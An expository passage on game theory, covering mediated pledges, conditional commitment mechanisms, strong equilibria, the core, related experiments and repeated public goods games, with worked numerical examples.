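The mediator's response must be able to hurt the coalition, which is not always possible. In one of Peleg and Procaccia's examples, five voters choose among four options, and the option with the most votes wins. Option $a$ wins with two votes because the other three voters, who all like $a$ least, split their votes. If those three agree on another option, it wins however the other two vote, so no mediator can prevent it.

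### All-or-nothing pledges in the linear game

In the linear public goods game, the mediator contributes all of everyone's tokens if all $n$ players pledge. If anyone does not pledge, the mediator keeps the pledgers' tokens for them, and the others choose whether to contribute. The table shows a player's payoffs in the running example.

| What the other three do | Pledge | Contribute directly | Keep |
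|---|---|---|---|
| All three pledge | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Not all pledge, and $c$ contribute directly | $1 + 0.4c$ | $0.4 + 0.4c$ | $1 + 0.4c$ |

Pledging is weakly dominant. It beats keeping if all the others pledge and gives the same payoff otherwise, and it always beats contributing directly.

To see that universal pledging is a TU strong equilibrium, suppose that a coalition of $k$ players deviates from it. At least one member no longer pledges, so the mediator contributes nothing. If $c$ members contribute directly, the coalition's total is

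$$(k - c) + ckm = k + c(km - 1).$$

If everyone pledges, the coalition's total payoff is $knm$. If $km \le 1$, its total after deviating is at most $k$, which is less than $knm$ because $nm > 1$. If $km > 1$, a deviating coalition does best when all its members contribute, which gives it $k^2m$. This is less than $knm$ unless $k = n$, when they are equal. So no coalition can raise its total payoff by deviating.

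| Size of coalition | Total if everyone pledges | Highest total after deviating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The last column lists the amounts each coalition can secure in the core calculation, because anyone who leaves now faces outsiders who contribute nothing.

Universal pledging is also the only TU strong equilibrium. Such an equilibrium must have the highest total payoff, so every player must contribute their token. This happens only if all players pledge or all contribute directly. If all contribute directly, any one player gains $1 - m$ by keeping their token.

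The same is true under Aumann's version. Contributing directly is strictly dominated, so nobody does it in a Nash equilibrium. Any Nash equilibrium other than universal pledging leaves everyone with 1, so all players would gain by pledging together. Such equilibria exist whenever at least two players refuse and nobody contributes directly, as with the contract that needed every signature.

Universal pledging is not a strict equilibrium, because all players could leave the mediator together, contribute directly and get the same payoffs. This tie alone gives them no reason to give up the protection of the pledge. But any cost of pledging, however small, would leave the game without a strong equilibrium, as with the deposit fee discussed earlier. An outside bonus of 0.01 to each player when all pledge would make universal pledging strict.

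In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the pledge has an even stronger property. No group can find a joint choice that all its members prefer to delegating to a mediator, whatever the players outside the group do. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz study this property in *Group Dominant Strategies* and show that, in a sense, this is the only game where a mediator can achieve it if the mediator knows only who has delegated. The running example lacks the property because, if player 4 refuses, the other three get 1 each by pledging but would get 1.2 each by contributing directly.

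### Three pledges out of four

A lower requirement would let those three players go ahead. Suppose the mediator contributes the pledgers' tokens whenever at least three of the four players pledge. Then it is no longer a Nash equilibrium for everyone to pledge, because if one player withdraws, the other three still contribute and the player who withdrew gets 2.2 instead of 1.6.

The four profiles with exactly three pledgers are Nash equilibria, as with the losing contract that needed only three signatures. Each pledger gets 1.2 and the outsider gets 2.2. These profiles are strong in Aumann's version but not TU strong, because their total of 5.8 is below the 6.4 from full contribution.

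The outsider and two of the pledgers can gain by deviating from such a profile together. If the outsider also pledges, their combined payoff rises from 4.6 to 4.8, so the two pledgers can compensate the outsider for joining. But once all four tokens are in, any player can gain 0.6 by withdrawing. The game therefore has no TU strong equilibrium, even though its mediator contributes in more cases than the one that requires unanimity.

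A threshold below three would not work in the running example, because when only one or two players contribute, they end up worse off than if they had kept their tokens.

### One refusal stops everything

When pledges require unanimity, a single refusal cancels all contributions. If each player pledges independently with a probability of 95%, the chance that everyone does is 81% in a group of four, 46% in a group of fifteen and less than 1% in a group of a hundred. If the agreement fails, the group goes without the public good, but pledgers lose nothing by having pledged, so unlike players in a stag hunt, they have no reason to hesitate out of fear.

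A player may refuse to pledge because they value the public good less than the others do. Suppose each contributed token gives player 4 only 0.2. Player 4 then gets 0.8 from full contribution but 1 from refusing, so a pledge that requires everyone fails. The other three could still gain if the pledge needed only three players to take effect. They could also pay player 4 slightly more than 0.2 to join, since each of them gains 0.6 from full contribution.

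Unanimity deters free riding only if the first offer is final. If player 4 refuses, the other three have 1 each and could make a new unanimous pledge among themselves, which would give them 1.2 each and player 4 2.2. A player who expects the others to do this gains by refusing. Strong equilibrium does not capture this problem because its definition takes the mediator's rule as fixed.

The mediator can respond less harshly to a refusal and still keep universal pledging stable. In the running example, a lone refuser must end up with less than 1.6, so the mediator can contribute at most one of the other three tokens. Suppose it contributes one of the pledgers' tokens, chosen at random, when exactly three players pledge, and none when fewer do. A lone refuser then gets 1.4, and the pledgers expect about 1.07 each instead of the 1 they would get if the mediator contributed nothing. Universal pledging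 is still a TU strong equilibrium, because every coalition of one, two or three players would lower its total payoff by deviating. The pledgers bear some risk, since the one whose token is contributed ends with only 0.4.

### What groups do with an all-or-nothing pledge

Gürdal and colleagues tested the unanimous pledge in a laboratory. They first prove that it gives a strong equilibrium in the linear game, but their Proposition 1 mistakenly reverses the inequality in the condition on returns. It requires each player's return to be below $1/n$, while the proof and the rest of the paper use a return above $1/n$, which is the condition $nm > 1$.

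They also consider pledges of a fraction $q$ of each token, and state that these too are strong equilibria if the return is at least $1/(nq)$. This cannot be right for any $q$ below 1, because all players together would gain by contributing everything directly. In the running example with $q = 0.9$, each player gets 1.54 from the pledge and 1.6 from full contribution.

In the experiment, run at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul in 2018, 96 undergraduates played in fixed groups of four for ten periods. Each subject had 20 points per period, and each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every member, as in the running example but with 20 tokens instead of one. In every period, subjects decided whether to consent to an agreement and how much they would contribute if it failed. The agreement took effect only if all four consented. It committed everyone to contribute 20 points in the FULL treatment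 and 10 in the HALF treatment, with 12 groups in each.

It is a strong equilibrium for everyone to consent to the FULL agreement and to contribute little if it fails. The HALF treatment has no strong equilibrium. Consent by everyone is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player 26 points, but all four could get 32 each by contributing everything directly. Contributing everything directly is not a Nash equilibrium, because each player would then gain by contributing less.

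| | FULL | HALF |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subjects who consented, first period | 83% | 83% |
| Share of subjects who consented, all periods | 93% | 81% |
| Groups that reached agreement, first period | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Groups that reached agreement, last period | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Agreements in all periods | 93 of 120 | 56 of 120 |
| Payoff with agreement | 32 | 26 |
| Average payoff without agreement | 21.8 | 23.7 |

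From the third period on, the average contribution in the FULL treatment was at least 75% of the endowment. In the HALF treatment it always stayed below 50%. The differences in consent, agreements and contributions over all periods were statistically significant.

The results also show how often agreements can fail when a single refusal blocks them. In the FULL treatment, 93% of subjects consented, but agreements failed in more than a fifth of cases. In the HALF treatment, 81% consented, and agreements formed less than half the time.

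Subjects learned to protect themselves by making the best choice, which is to consent and to contribute nothing if the agreement fails. About a fifth of subjects in the FULL treatment did this at the start, and more than half did by the tenth period. Consenting subjects in that treatment offered to contribute 2.4 points on average if the agreement failed. Someone who refused and contributed nothing against three such players would get about 23 points, compared with 32 from the agreement.

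In the HALF treatment, subjects who refused offered 9.2 points on average, while those who consented offered 3.9. Gürdal and colleagues suggest that some refused to signal that the group could do better than 10 points each. These offers shrank towards the end as others failed to match them.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of strong equilibrium, because the FULL agreement also paid about 10 points more than failure did, while the HALF agreement paid about 2 points more. Both treatments included the pledge, so the experiment cannot measure how much the pledge itself raised contributions. A version of the study appeared in 2024 as *How to increase and sustain cooperation in public goods games* in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*.

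### Thresholds that players choose themselves

A designer who sets the threshold must know how much the players value the public good. The mechanism in Reischmann's *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) removes this requirement by letting each player choose a threshold. Each of $n$ players names a number $k$ from 1 to $n+1$, which means "I will contribute if at least $k$ players do, including me". A player who names 1 contributes unconditionally, and a player who names $n+1$ refuses to contribute. The mechanism then selects the largest group of contributors that satisfies every member's condition.

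Reischmann's example has five players and a return of 0.4. If three players name 3 and the other two refuse, the three contribute and get 1.2 each, and the other two get 2.2 each. If any of the three withdraws, contributions stop. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as are profiles with four or five contributors and the one in which everyone refuses. More generally, an outcome can occur in a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player is worse off than with no contributions.

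To narrow down the possible outcomes, Reischmann models how players adjust over repeated rounds. Players change the number they name only if the change does not hurt them when the others keep theirs, and they avoid numbers that others could exploit. For example, if four players contribute and one lowers their number from 4 to 3, another contributor may be able to withdraw without stopping the rest. Play settles only on outcomes that are strictly Pareto efficient and better than no contributions for everyone who values the good. Outcomes with three, four or five contributors all qualify, so the process need not lead to full contribution.

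Gürdal and colleagues describe full contribution as the only strong equilibrium outcome of this example. That is correct under the TU version, because the total payoff is 10 with five contributors, 9 with four and 8 with three. Under Aumann's version, which they use, outcomes with three or four contributors are also strong, because non-contributors could gain only if others contributed more, and the contributors cannot all do better by themselves.

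Reischmann and Oechssler tested the mechanism in *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (2018). Gürdal and colleagues report that players had different returns from the public good and knew one another's returns in only some treatments. Contributions were higher than in an ordinary public goods game, and the results mostly confirmed the prediction that play would settle on efficient outcomes.

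Oechssler (2026) proposes the most recent version in the theoretical paper *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*. It covers games in which others' contributions never hurt a player and some Nash equilibrium is worse for everyone than another outcome. These include prisoner's dilemmas and many stag hunts. In each round, every player submits two statements of the form "I will contribute this much if the others contribute at least that much". The mechanism picks an outcome that satisfies at least one statement from each player, or the original equilibrium if no such outcome exists.

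The second statement lets players propose an improvement without risking what they already have. Suppose everyone in the running example contributes half a token and gets 1.3. If a player replaced their promise with an offer of a whole token in return for three from the others, contributions would fall to zero unless the others made the same change. With two statements, the player can keep the old promise and add the new one.

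After each round, the mechanism rewrites all statements to match the outcome it has chosen and announces them. Oechssler proves that play then converges to Pareto-optimal outcomes, even if players do not know one another's preferences. The proof assumes that players react only to the latest announcement, expect the others to keep their statements unchanged, and avoid promises that could leave them worse off. Oechssler argues that these assumptions are plausible because players see nothing else to base their expectations on, but they do not follow from the payoffs. In a single round, the mechanism still has many Nash equilibria, including the original bad one. Some players may also free-ride in the Pareto-optimal outcomes, since the paper does not add up payoffs across players.

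The 2026 paper cites a 2025 study by Casari, Ordaz Cuevas and Tavoni, which found that such a mechanism works in groups of up to 15. The paper reports no new experiment, but it describes a fundraiser for Ukraine in which each participant promised to donate a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised at least the same amount. The campaign raised more than €60,000.

Oechssler's mechanism needs no central authority to enforce a treaty if each player can bind itself. A country could do this by passing a law that takes effect when others contribute enough. The best-known example of such a law is the US National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each state that joins commits its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the member states together have at least 270 electors. A state that joins early therefore gives up nothing until enough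 others have joined. The compact does not need every state to join, because 270 electors decide the election whatever the remaining states do.

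## Commitments that depend on how much others contribute

An all-or-nothing pledge contains one contribution and one condition. A more flexible offer is a rule that sets a player's contribution for every level the others might choose. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) analyses a mechanism that collects such rules from all players at once and carries out the largest contributions that every rule allows. Apart from some cases with ties, the mechanism's strong equilibrium outcomes are exactly the core outcomes of the original game.

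### How the mechanism works

Each player $i$ supplies an amount $q_i$ of a public good. A player acting alone does best to supply the same amount $q_i^0$ whatever the others do. Heitzig works with the additional contribution $a_i = q_i - q_i^0$, which cannot be negative. Players prefer to contribute less. Nobody loses when others contribute more, so the game has positive externalities.

Each player submits a conditional commitment function $c_i$. It gives the most that player $i$ agrees to add for each combination of the others' additional contributions, and it may never fall when the others contribute more. A profile $a$ is consistent if it respects every player's limit:

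$$a_i \le c_i(a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

The mechanism carries out the largest consistent profile. A largest one always exists because, if two profiles are consistent, so is the profile in which each player contributes the larger of their two amounts. The others contribute at least as much in this profile as in either original, so no player's limit is lower.

Suppose two players each receive $q_1 + q_2 - q^2/2$, where $q$ is the player's own supply. A player acting alone supplies 1, since the next unit would cost more than the 1 it brings, and each ends with 1.5. Counting both players' benefits, each should supply 2, which gives each of them 2. In terms of additional contributions, player 1's payoff is

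$$u_1 = 1.5 + a_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2,$$

and player 2's is the same with the labels swapped. The best total is at $a = (1, 1)$.

Each player can submit a step function through this point: "I will add 1 if you add at least 1, and otherwise nothing." The only consistent outcomes are then (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the mechanism carries out (1, 1). If player 1 instead offers $x$ below 1, player 2 adds nothing and player 1 gets $1.5 - x^2/2$, which is at most 1.5. Offering more than 1 raises player 1's cost without increasing player 2's contribution.

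Choosing the largest profile matters because doing nothing is also consistent with these offers. Heitzig considers a version that carries out the smallest profile in which everyone contributes at least what their function specifies. In that version, additional contributions are zero in every Nash equilibrium in step functions.

Commitments can also link different kinds of action. Heitzig reconstructs the deal that seven governments made at the 1978 Bonn summit as a circle of conditions. The United States would reduce oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would cut tariffs if Germany stimulated growth, and so on through Britain, Japan and Canada back to the United States. Two further promises were unconditional. If any government in the circle withdrew, all the conditional promises would lapse. Heitzig thinks it plausible that these commitments would have formed a Nash equilibrium, but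 cannot check this without knowing the governments' payoffs.

### Which outcomes are stable

By Heitzig's Theorem 1, a profile $a$ is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium in definite strategies exactly when $u_i(a) \ge u_i^0$ for every player $i$, where $u_i^0$ is player $i$'s payoff without coordination. If everyone submits a step function through $a$, a player who offers less loses the others' additional contributions and gets at most $u_i^0$. No equilibrium can give a player less than $u_i^0$, because that player could avoid this by offering nothing.

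This condition admits many poor outcomes. In the two-player example, these include (0, 0), where nothing improves, and (2, 2), where both players contribute so much that their payoffs return to 1.5.

Theorem 2 shows that the strong equilibrium outcomes are exactly the core profiles. A profile is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by choosing its own contributions while outsiders contribute nothing. To see why core outcomes are stable, suppose that everyone submits a step function through a core profile and a group then changes its functions. If any member now contributes less than their part, every outsider's condition fails and the outsiders contribute nothing. By the definition of the core, the group then cannot make all its members better off. If every member still contributes at least their part, the outsiders contribute what they did before, so the members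 can only add to their own contributions. They cannot all gain from this if the profile is strictly Pareto efficient, since no outsider would lose.

Conversely, an outcome outside the core is not strong, because some group could do better alone and its members can commit to doing so. Outsiders' contributions cannot fall below zero, so the group gets at least what it would get alone.

In the two-player example, the core consists of the profiles with $a_1 a_2 = 1$ in which neither player adds more than about 1.26.

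| Additional contributions | Payoffs | Nash outcome | Strong outcome (Aumann) | TU strong outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5, 1.5 | yes | no | no |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.88, 1.88 | yes | no | no |
| (1.25, 0.8) | 1.52, 2.43 | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 1) | 2, 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| (2, 2) | 1.5, 1.5 | yes | no | no |

Cooperation is not the only strong equilibrium under Aumann's version, because every division of the gains along the core curve is one. Under the transferable-utility (TU) version, only (1, 1) remains, with a total payoff of 4.

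The running example has five core profiles: full contribution and the four profiles in which exactly three players contribute. Those four are stable for the same reason as under the contract that needed only three signatures. Only full contribution is TU strong.

### Weak and strict preferences

Heitzig's appendix qualifies the word "exactly" in Theorem 2. A profile is in the weak core if no group can make all its members strictly better off, and in the strict core if no group can make one member better off without making another worse off. Heitzig proves that the outcomes of super strong equilibria, called "strictly strong" in the paper, are exactly the strict core. Every outcome of a strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense lies in the weak core, but the proof of the converse also requires the profile to be strictly Pareto efficient.

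For example, suppose players 1 and 2 can each give up to two whole units of work. Each unit lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, but only if player 3 lends them a hall. Lending the hall lowers player 3's payoff by 1, and player 3 gains 2 if both of the others give at least one unit. Further units bring player 3 nothing. If players 1 and 2 give one unit each and player 3 lends the hall, everyone gets 1. This outcome is in the weak core, because no change makes all three better off and no smaller group can achieve a positive payoff for all its members. But players 1 and 2 can both commit to two units and get 2 each. Player 3's commitment cannot shrink when the others do more, so they still have the hall. The profile is therefore not a strong outcome.

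The gap disappears in this example if the hall's hours are divisible and the value of the work rises in proportion to them. Player 3 could then lend the hall for slightly less time while the others worked more. All three would gain, so the original profile would not be in the weak core either.

Heitzig's framework also lets players leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, as governments might when costs and benefits are hard to compare. The fewer comparisons players can make, the fewer deviations count as improvements and the larger the core becomes. If no player can weigh the costs of contributing against the benefits at all, the core contains every profile except those with exactly one contributor.

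### Why coalition-proofness adds almost nothing

In Fligler's three-player game, a pair could gain by defecting together, but each member then wanted to abandon the plan, so full cooperation was coalition-proof but not strong. Conditional commitments remove most of the difference between these two properties, because a deviating group can use them to bind its own members.

Suppose a coalition-proof outcome were not strong. Take the smallest group that can profit from deviating, and let it choose a deviation that it cannot improve on further. Its members can write this deviation as step functions that depend on one another's contributions. If some members then gained by contributing less, the rest of the group would stop contributing. The defectors could have made the same gain by deviating on their own, so the group would not have been the smallest. If some members instead gained by contributing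 at least as much, nobody else in the group would lose, so the group could have improved on its deviation. No subgroup can therefore gain by deviating further, which contradicts the assumption that the original outcome was coalition-proof.

The argument requires that a best deviation of this kind exists. One always exists when players have finitely many possible contributions. Otherwise, a group might be able to keep improving its plan without ever reaching a best one.

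### When the core is non-empty

If the core is empty, the mechanism has no strong equilibrium. Heitzig proves that the core is non-empty when each player's payoff has the form

$$u_i(a) = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} a_j\Big) - g_i(a_i),$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are not negative, the benefit $f_i$ has constant or increasing returns, and the cost $g_i$ can take any form. The linear public goods game and the two-player example both qualify. Benefits with diminishing returns do not, although such games may still have a core.

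The size of the core also depends on what outsiders do when a group leaves. Chander and Tulkens (1997) emphasise this for cross-border pollution in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*. In Heitzig's mechanism, outsiders whose conditions fail return to the level they would choose on their own. This threat is credible because they lose nothing by carrying it out.

Heitzig describes the mechanism as the first known to produce the core of public goods games in a single round. The earlier *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) covers a simpler case, in which players offer money towards a streetlight. If the offers cover the cost, the light goes up, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. Suppose the light costs 3 and is worth 2 to each of two players. Any offers that add up to 3, with neither above 2, form a strong equilibrium, because a player who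 offers less loses the light. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that the core is exactly the set of outcomes that remain after removing dominated strategies and equilibria that small mistakes would upset. *A group incentive compatible mechanism yielding core allocations* (1979) deals with strong equilibrium and the core in economies with public goods.

Bagnoli and Lipman's one-round game does not guarantee efficiency when the group can buy different numbers of streetlights, so they use several rounds. They explain that a small cut in one player's contribution must cause a relatively large fall in the public good. Commitment functions create such a fall even when the good is perfectly divisible. In the two-player example, a player who adds 0.99 instead of 1 loses the other player's entire additional unit.

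### Three firms that restrict output

In Heitzig's first three-player example, the players are firms that sell the same product at a price of 4 minus their total output. Each unit costs 1 to make. Without an agreement, each firm produces 0.75 and earns about 0.56. Together they earn the most, 2.25, if they cut total output by 0.75. The "public good" here is the higher price, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

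Every efficient agreement cuts total output by 0.75, but the firms can divide the cuts in many ways. No firm will accept a cut above 3/8, since it would earn less than without an agreement. Each firm must also cut at least 3/32, because otherwise the other two would earn less than the 81/64 they could make together while the third firm produced 0.75. All the divisions within these limits form the core, which is a hexagon when plotted.

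In Heitzig's example, the three firms make cuts of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2 and earn profits of about 0.68, 0.75 and 0.83. Side payments do not narrow the choice among core points, because total profit is 2.25 at every one. Each of these agreements is a strong outcome under transferable utility, but only a weak one, since all three firms could move to a different division without changing the total.

### Three countries that cut emissions

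The emissions example is different because the countries have different costs and benefits. Country $i$ cuts emissions by $q_i$, total cuts are $Q$, and welfare is

$$v_i = \beta_i Q - \frac{q_i^2}{2\gamma_i}, \qquad \beta = (1,\ 1.5,\ 2), \quad \gamma = (2,\ 1,\ 1.5).$$

Country 1 can cut emissions most cheaply but benefits least from the cuts.

| | Cuts by countries 1, 2, 3 | Welfare of countries 1, 2, 3 | Total |
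|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 2, 1.5, 3 | 5.5, 8.63, 10 | 24.13 |
| Highest total welfare | 9, 4.5, 6.75 | 0, 20.25, 25.31 | 45.56 |
| One core profile | 5.5, 5.5, 8.25 | 11.69, 13.75, 15.81 | 41.25 |

The profile with the highest total is outside the core because country 1 would do better on its own. Heitzig writes that the mechanism can still sustain this profile, and every other Pareto-efficient profile, as an ordinary Nash equilibrium. This contradicts the condition in Theorem 1, which requires every country to get at least what it gets without coordination. Country 1 gets 0 in this profile but could secure 5.5, its payoff without coordination, by committing to nothing.

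The third row is one of many core profiles. In it, country 1 contributes less and the other two contribute more. All three gain compared with no coordination, and no pair could match its combined welfare by acting alone, but total welfare is 4.31 below the maximum.

Side payments would let the countries recover this loss. If they make the cuts with the highest total, and country 1 receives about 5.1 from country 2 and 8.1 from country 3, each country is about 1.4 better off than in the third row. If the countries can make such payments but leave them out of their commitments, the mechanism has no TU strong equilibrium, because such an equilibrium must have the highest total and country 1 would refuse to take part in it without being paid.

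Commitments in Heitzig's framework can include payments, since a payment costs the payer and helps the recipient, like any other contribution. Country 3 could promise money on condition that country 1 cuts its emissions by 9. The cuts would then be unique, but country 1 could end up with anything from 5.5 to 23.25, depending on the payments.

### Can players find a core outcome?

Heitzig also studies whether players can reach the core by adjusting their functions one at a time, without negotiating. Everyone starts by offering nothing. On each turn, one player picks a favourite from the outcomes that the others' functions allow, then submits a function through that point. This can be a step function, an indifference-curve function, or anything between the two. An indifference-curve function offers as much as possible while keeping the player's payoff at least as high as at the chosen point.

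By Theorem 3, if players always submit the indifference-curve function, the outcome is in the core once each has had one turn. In the two-player example, player 1 moves first, when player 2 is offering nothing. Player 1 picks (0, 0) and offers to add $\sqrt{2a_2}$ if player 2 adds $a_2$. Any such exchange leaves player 1 with a payoff of 1.5. Player 2 then chooses the exchange it likes best, adding about 0.79 in return for 1.26. The outcome is at one end of the core, where player 2 gets 2.44 and player 1 still gets 1.5.

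The last player to move takes the whole gain, so the rule assumes that player 1 demands unusually little. Heitzig acknowledges that players early in the order would later see that they could have held out for more. In the emissions example, the six possible orders lead to the six corners of the core. Heitzig also states, without giving the proof, that if players foresee one another's choices and each commits only once, the outcome is the one the learning rule would reach with the order reversed.

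A more realistic rule has a random player move at each step and submit a random mixture of the two functions. Theorem 4 shows that if the outcomes settle under this rule, they almost certainly settle in the core. That they always settle is still a conjecture. In Heitzig's 100 simulations of the emissions example, with one country changing its law each year for 30 years, all but a very few got close to the core.

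Learning algorithms with less suitable rules have done worse. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the mechanism entered in a competition to design climate agreements for simulated countries. The team also tested the competition's reinforcement learning program on a simple game with two countries. The countries' combined payoff was 1.442 without an agreement and 1.496 at the optimum. They could reach the optimum if each offered a cut of 60% on condition that the average cut was at least 60%. The learning agents ended at around 1.47, about halfway between the two payoffs.

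Heitzig and colleagues blame the learning program more than the mechanism. Each agent treated the others as part of a fixed environment although they were learning too, and a better offer benefits an agent only after the others respond to it. Rewarding the agents for the group's payoff early in training did not help significantly. The agents also sometimes agreed to cut more than was efficient. They had trouble learning to return to the efficient level, because an agent that withdrew its largest offer before adding a smaller one could bring all cuts to zero.

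### What the commitments must be able to do

The results assume that players must carry out whatever the mechanism selects. In the two-player example, a player who could break the commitment after the other had contributed would get 2.5 instead of 2. Within a country, a regulator could run the mechanism, much as an exchange handles bids and offers. Between countries, each parliament could pass its own law, as the states in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact do. For smaller groups, Oechssler suggests deposits, contracts or programs that execute automatically. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that citizens could sue a government that ignored its law, but they add that weakly binding laws would need monitoring and sanctions, as treaties do. The simulations by Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance.

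Players must also be able to measure contributions and state their conditions precisely. In an example from Heitzig and colleagues, country A offers 1 gigatonne of carbon cuts for every 2 made worldwide, up to 10. Countries B, C and D each offer 8 if the world total reaches 30. All four conditions hold at cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8, which add up to 34, or 4 more than B, C and D require. B could therefore lower its offer to 4, and the total would be exactly 30, so the other three would still have to make their full cuts. If B, C and D had required 34, none of the four could have cut less without losing the others' contributions.

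With exact conditions, a small shortfall can end all cooperation. Indifference-curve functions support the same strong outcomes, but contributions fall more gradually. Suppose both players in the two-player example submit such functions through (1, 1), and player 2 then has to reduce its offer to 0.9. Player 1's contribution falls only to about 0.89, and player 2's payoff falls from 2 to about 1.99. With step functions, player 1 would contribute nothing, and player 2's payoff would fall to about 1.1.

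The equilibrium results also assume that players know one another's payoffs. The mechanism does not need this information, and the learning rule requires players to know only their own payoffs and the functions others have submitted. In a single round, however, players must guess which core profile the others have in mind. If each player in the two-player example insists on the best core outcome for themselves, each offers 0.79 in return for 1.26. Only (0, 0) is consistent with both demands, so each gets a payoff of 1.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can do better than 1.5 by accepting the other's terms. Both could gain by agreeing on new functions together, as strong equilibrium assumes they can.

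## Repeated play

Conditional commitments work because each player's contribution responds to what the others do. Players who meet repeatedly can respond to each other without a mediator or binding promise, by changing what they do in later rounds. A single round of the public goods game has no strong equilibrium, but the infinitely repeated game has one if the players care enough about the future.

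### What a group can hold on to

Aumann's 1959 paper showed that the strong equilibrium payoffs of an infinitely repeated game are exactly the payoffs in the beta-core of the game played once, as Sorin states the theorem in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*. Aumann's players care only about their long-run average payoff, so the results of any finite number of rounds don't matter to them. Members of a coalition, and the outsiders who respond to it, can coordinate through shared lotteries.

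A list of payoffs is in the beta-core if the players can produce it together and no coalition can improve on it. A coalition can improve on it if, for each choice the outsiders might make, it has a reply that gives every member more. Improving is harder under the alpha-core, where the coalition needs a single joint choice that gives every member more whatever the outsiders do.

Aumann shows the difference with a game in which players 1 and 2 jointly choose up or down and player 3 chooses left or right. The table gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2.

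| | Player 3 chooses left | Player 3 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| The pair chooses up | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| The pair chooses down | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

Players 1 and 2 can always reach (0, 0) if they know what player 3 will do, but if they must choose first, player 3 can always make one of them lose. So if an agreement gives each of them a payoff of −0.1, they can improve on it in the beta sense but not in the alpha sense.

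The beta version is the one needed for repeated games because a coalition can observe the outsiders' behaviour and adapt to it. Sorin cites a 1980 result by Mertens showing that a coalition can guarantee the same payoffs in the repeated game, by fixing a plan in advance, as it can always reach in a single round by replying to the outsiders' actions.

The proof of the theorem has two parts. If a list of payoffs is in the beta-core, the players can agree to produce it in every round. If a coalition deviates, the outsiders switch permanently to a joint choice that prevents the coalition from giving all its members more than before. If the list is not in the beta-core, some coalition can respond to anything the outsiders do in a way that gives all its members more. It can do this in every round, so no punishment deters it.

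In repeated play, a coalition must consider how outsiders will respond to its deviation. A lone defector in the running example still gets 2.2 in the first round, but only 1 once the others stop contributing. The alpha-core and the beta-core coincide in this example, so the long-run payoffs of strong equilibria are those of the core described earlier.

Ordinary Nash equilibrium is much less selective than strong Nash equilibrium. By the folk theorem, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than that player could secure alone. In the running example, these include 1.1 for everyone, but an equilibrium with those payoffs is not strong because all four players would gain by changing their plans together.

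### How patient the players must be

Aumann's players are infinitely patient. To see how much patience is necessary, suppose that a payoff in the next round is worth only $\delta$ times as much as the same payoff now, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. The four players in the running example agree to contribute in every round until somebody keeps a token, and to keep their own tokens in every later round.

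Take a coalition of $k$ players with $km < 1$. If its members keep their tokens, each gains $1 - km$ in that round, as in the one-shot game. From the next round on, nobody contributes, so each gets 1 instead of $nm$ and loses $nm - 1$ per round. The losses in all later rounds are worth $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(nm-1)$ now. They outweigh the gain, or at least match it, if

$$\delta \ge \frac{1 - km}{(n-k)m}.$$

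In the running example, the threshold is $0.6/1.2 = 0.5$ for one player and $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ for two. In either case, each defector loses 0.6 in every later round, but a lone defector gains 0.6 from the initial defection, while each member of a pair gains only 0.2. The threshold always falls as $k$ rises, so an agreement that deters single players also deters groups.

Coalitions with $km > 1$ need no deterrent, because they lose even in the round when they keep their tokens. Three players could contribute among themselves afterwards, but they would each get 1.2 instead of 1.6. Full contribution is therefore a TU strong equilibrium outcome whenever $\delta$ is at least 0.5.

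Cooperation is not necessarily harder to sustain in larger populations. With 100 players and $m$ still at 0.4, the threshold for a lone player is only 0.015, because a defector loses the contributions of 99 others. If the total return on a token instead stays at 1.6, $m$ falls to 0.016 and the threshold is about 0.62.

### Which outcomes are strong

When utility is transferable, full contribution in every round is the only strong outcome, because a strong equilibrium must then have the highest total payoff. Each round has some weight, so the total must be 6.4 in every round. If players cared only about long-run averages, a few lapses would make no difference.

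The division of the 6.4 is less settled, because the players may also agree to pay one another in each round. Suppose players 2, 3 and 4 each pay player 1 an amount of 0.2 per round, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2.2 and the others 1.4 each. Anyone who withholds a payment triggers the same punishment as someone who keeps a token. A payer who withholds both gets 2.2 once and 1 afterwards, so the agreement holds if $\delta$ is at least

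$$\frac{2.2 - 1.4}{2.2 - 1} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Larger groups require no more patience than this. The lower a payer's share, the more patience the agreement needs, and the threshold approaches 1 as the share falls toward 1.

Aumann's version also admits paths with a lower total payoff. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 contribute in every round and player 4 never does, so the payoffs are (1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 2.2), a total of 5.8. As with the contract that needed only three signatures, player 4 will not join any deviation and the other three cannot do better on their own. A contributor who quits gets 1.8 in that round and 1 in each later round, so no one quits if $\delta$ is at least 0.75. Permanent free-riding by one player is therefore also a strong outcome.

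### Would the group carry out the punishment?

All these results rely on a threat to stop contributing forever. Suppose player 1 keeps a token. If the players carry out the threat, each gets 1 in every later round, but if they all ignore the defection, each gets 1.6. A player who expects to be forgiven therefore expects 2.2 once and 1.6 from then on by defecting, so the threat no longer deters anyone.

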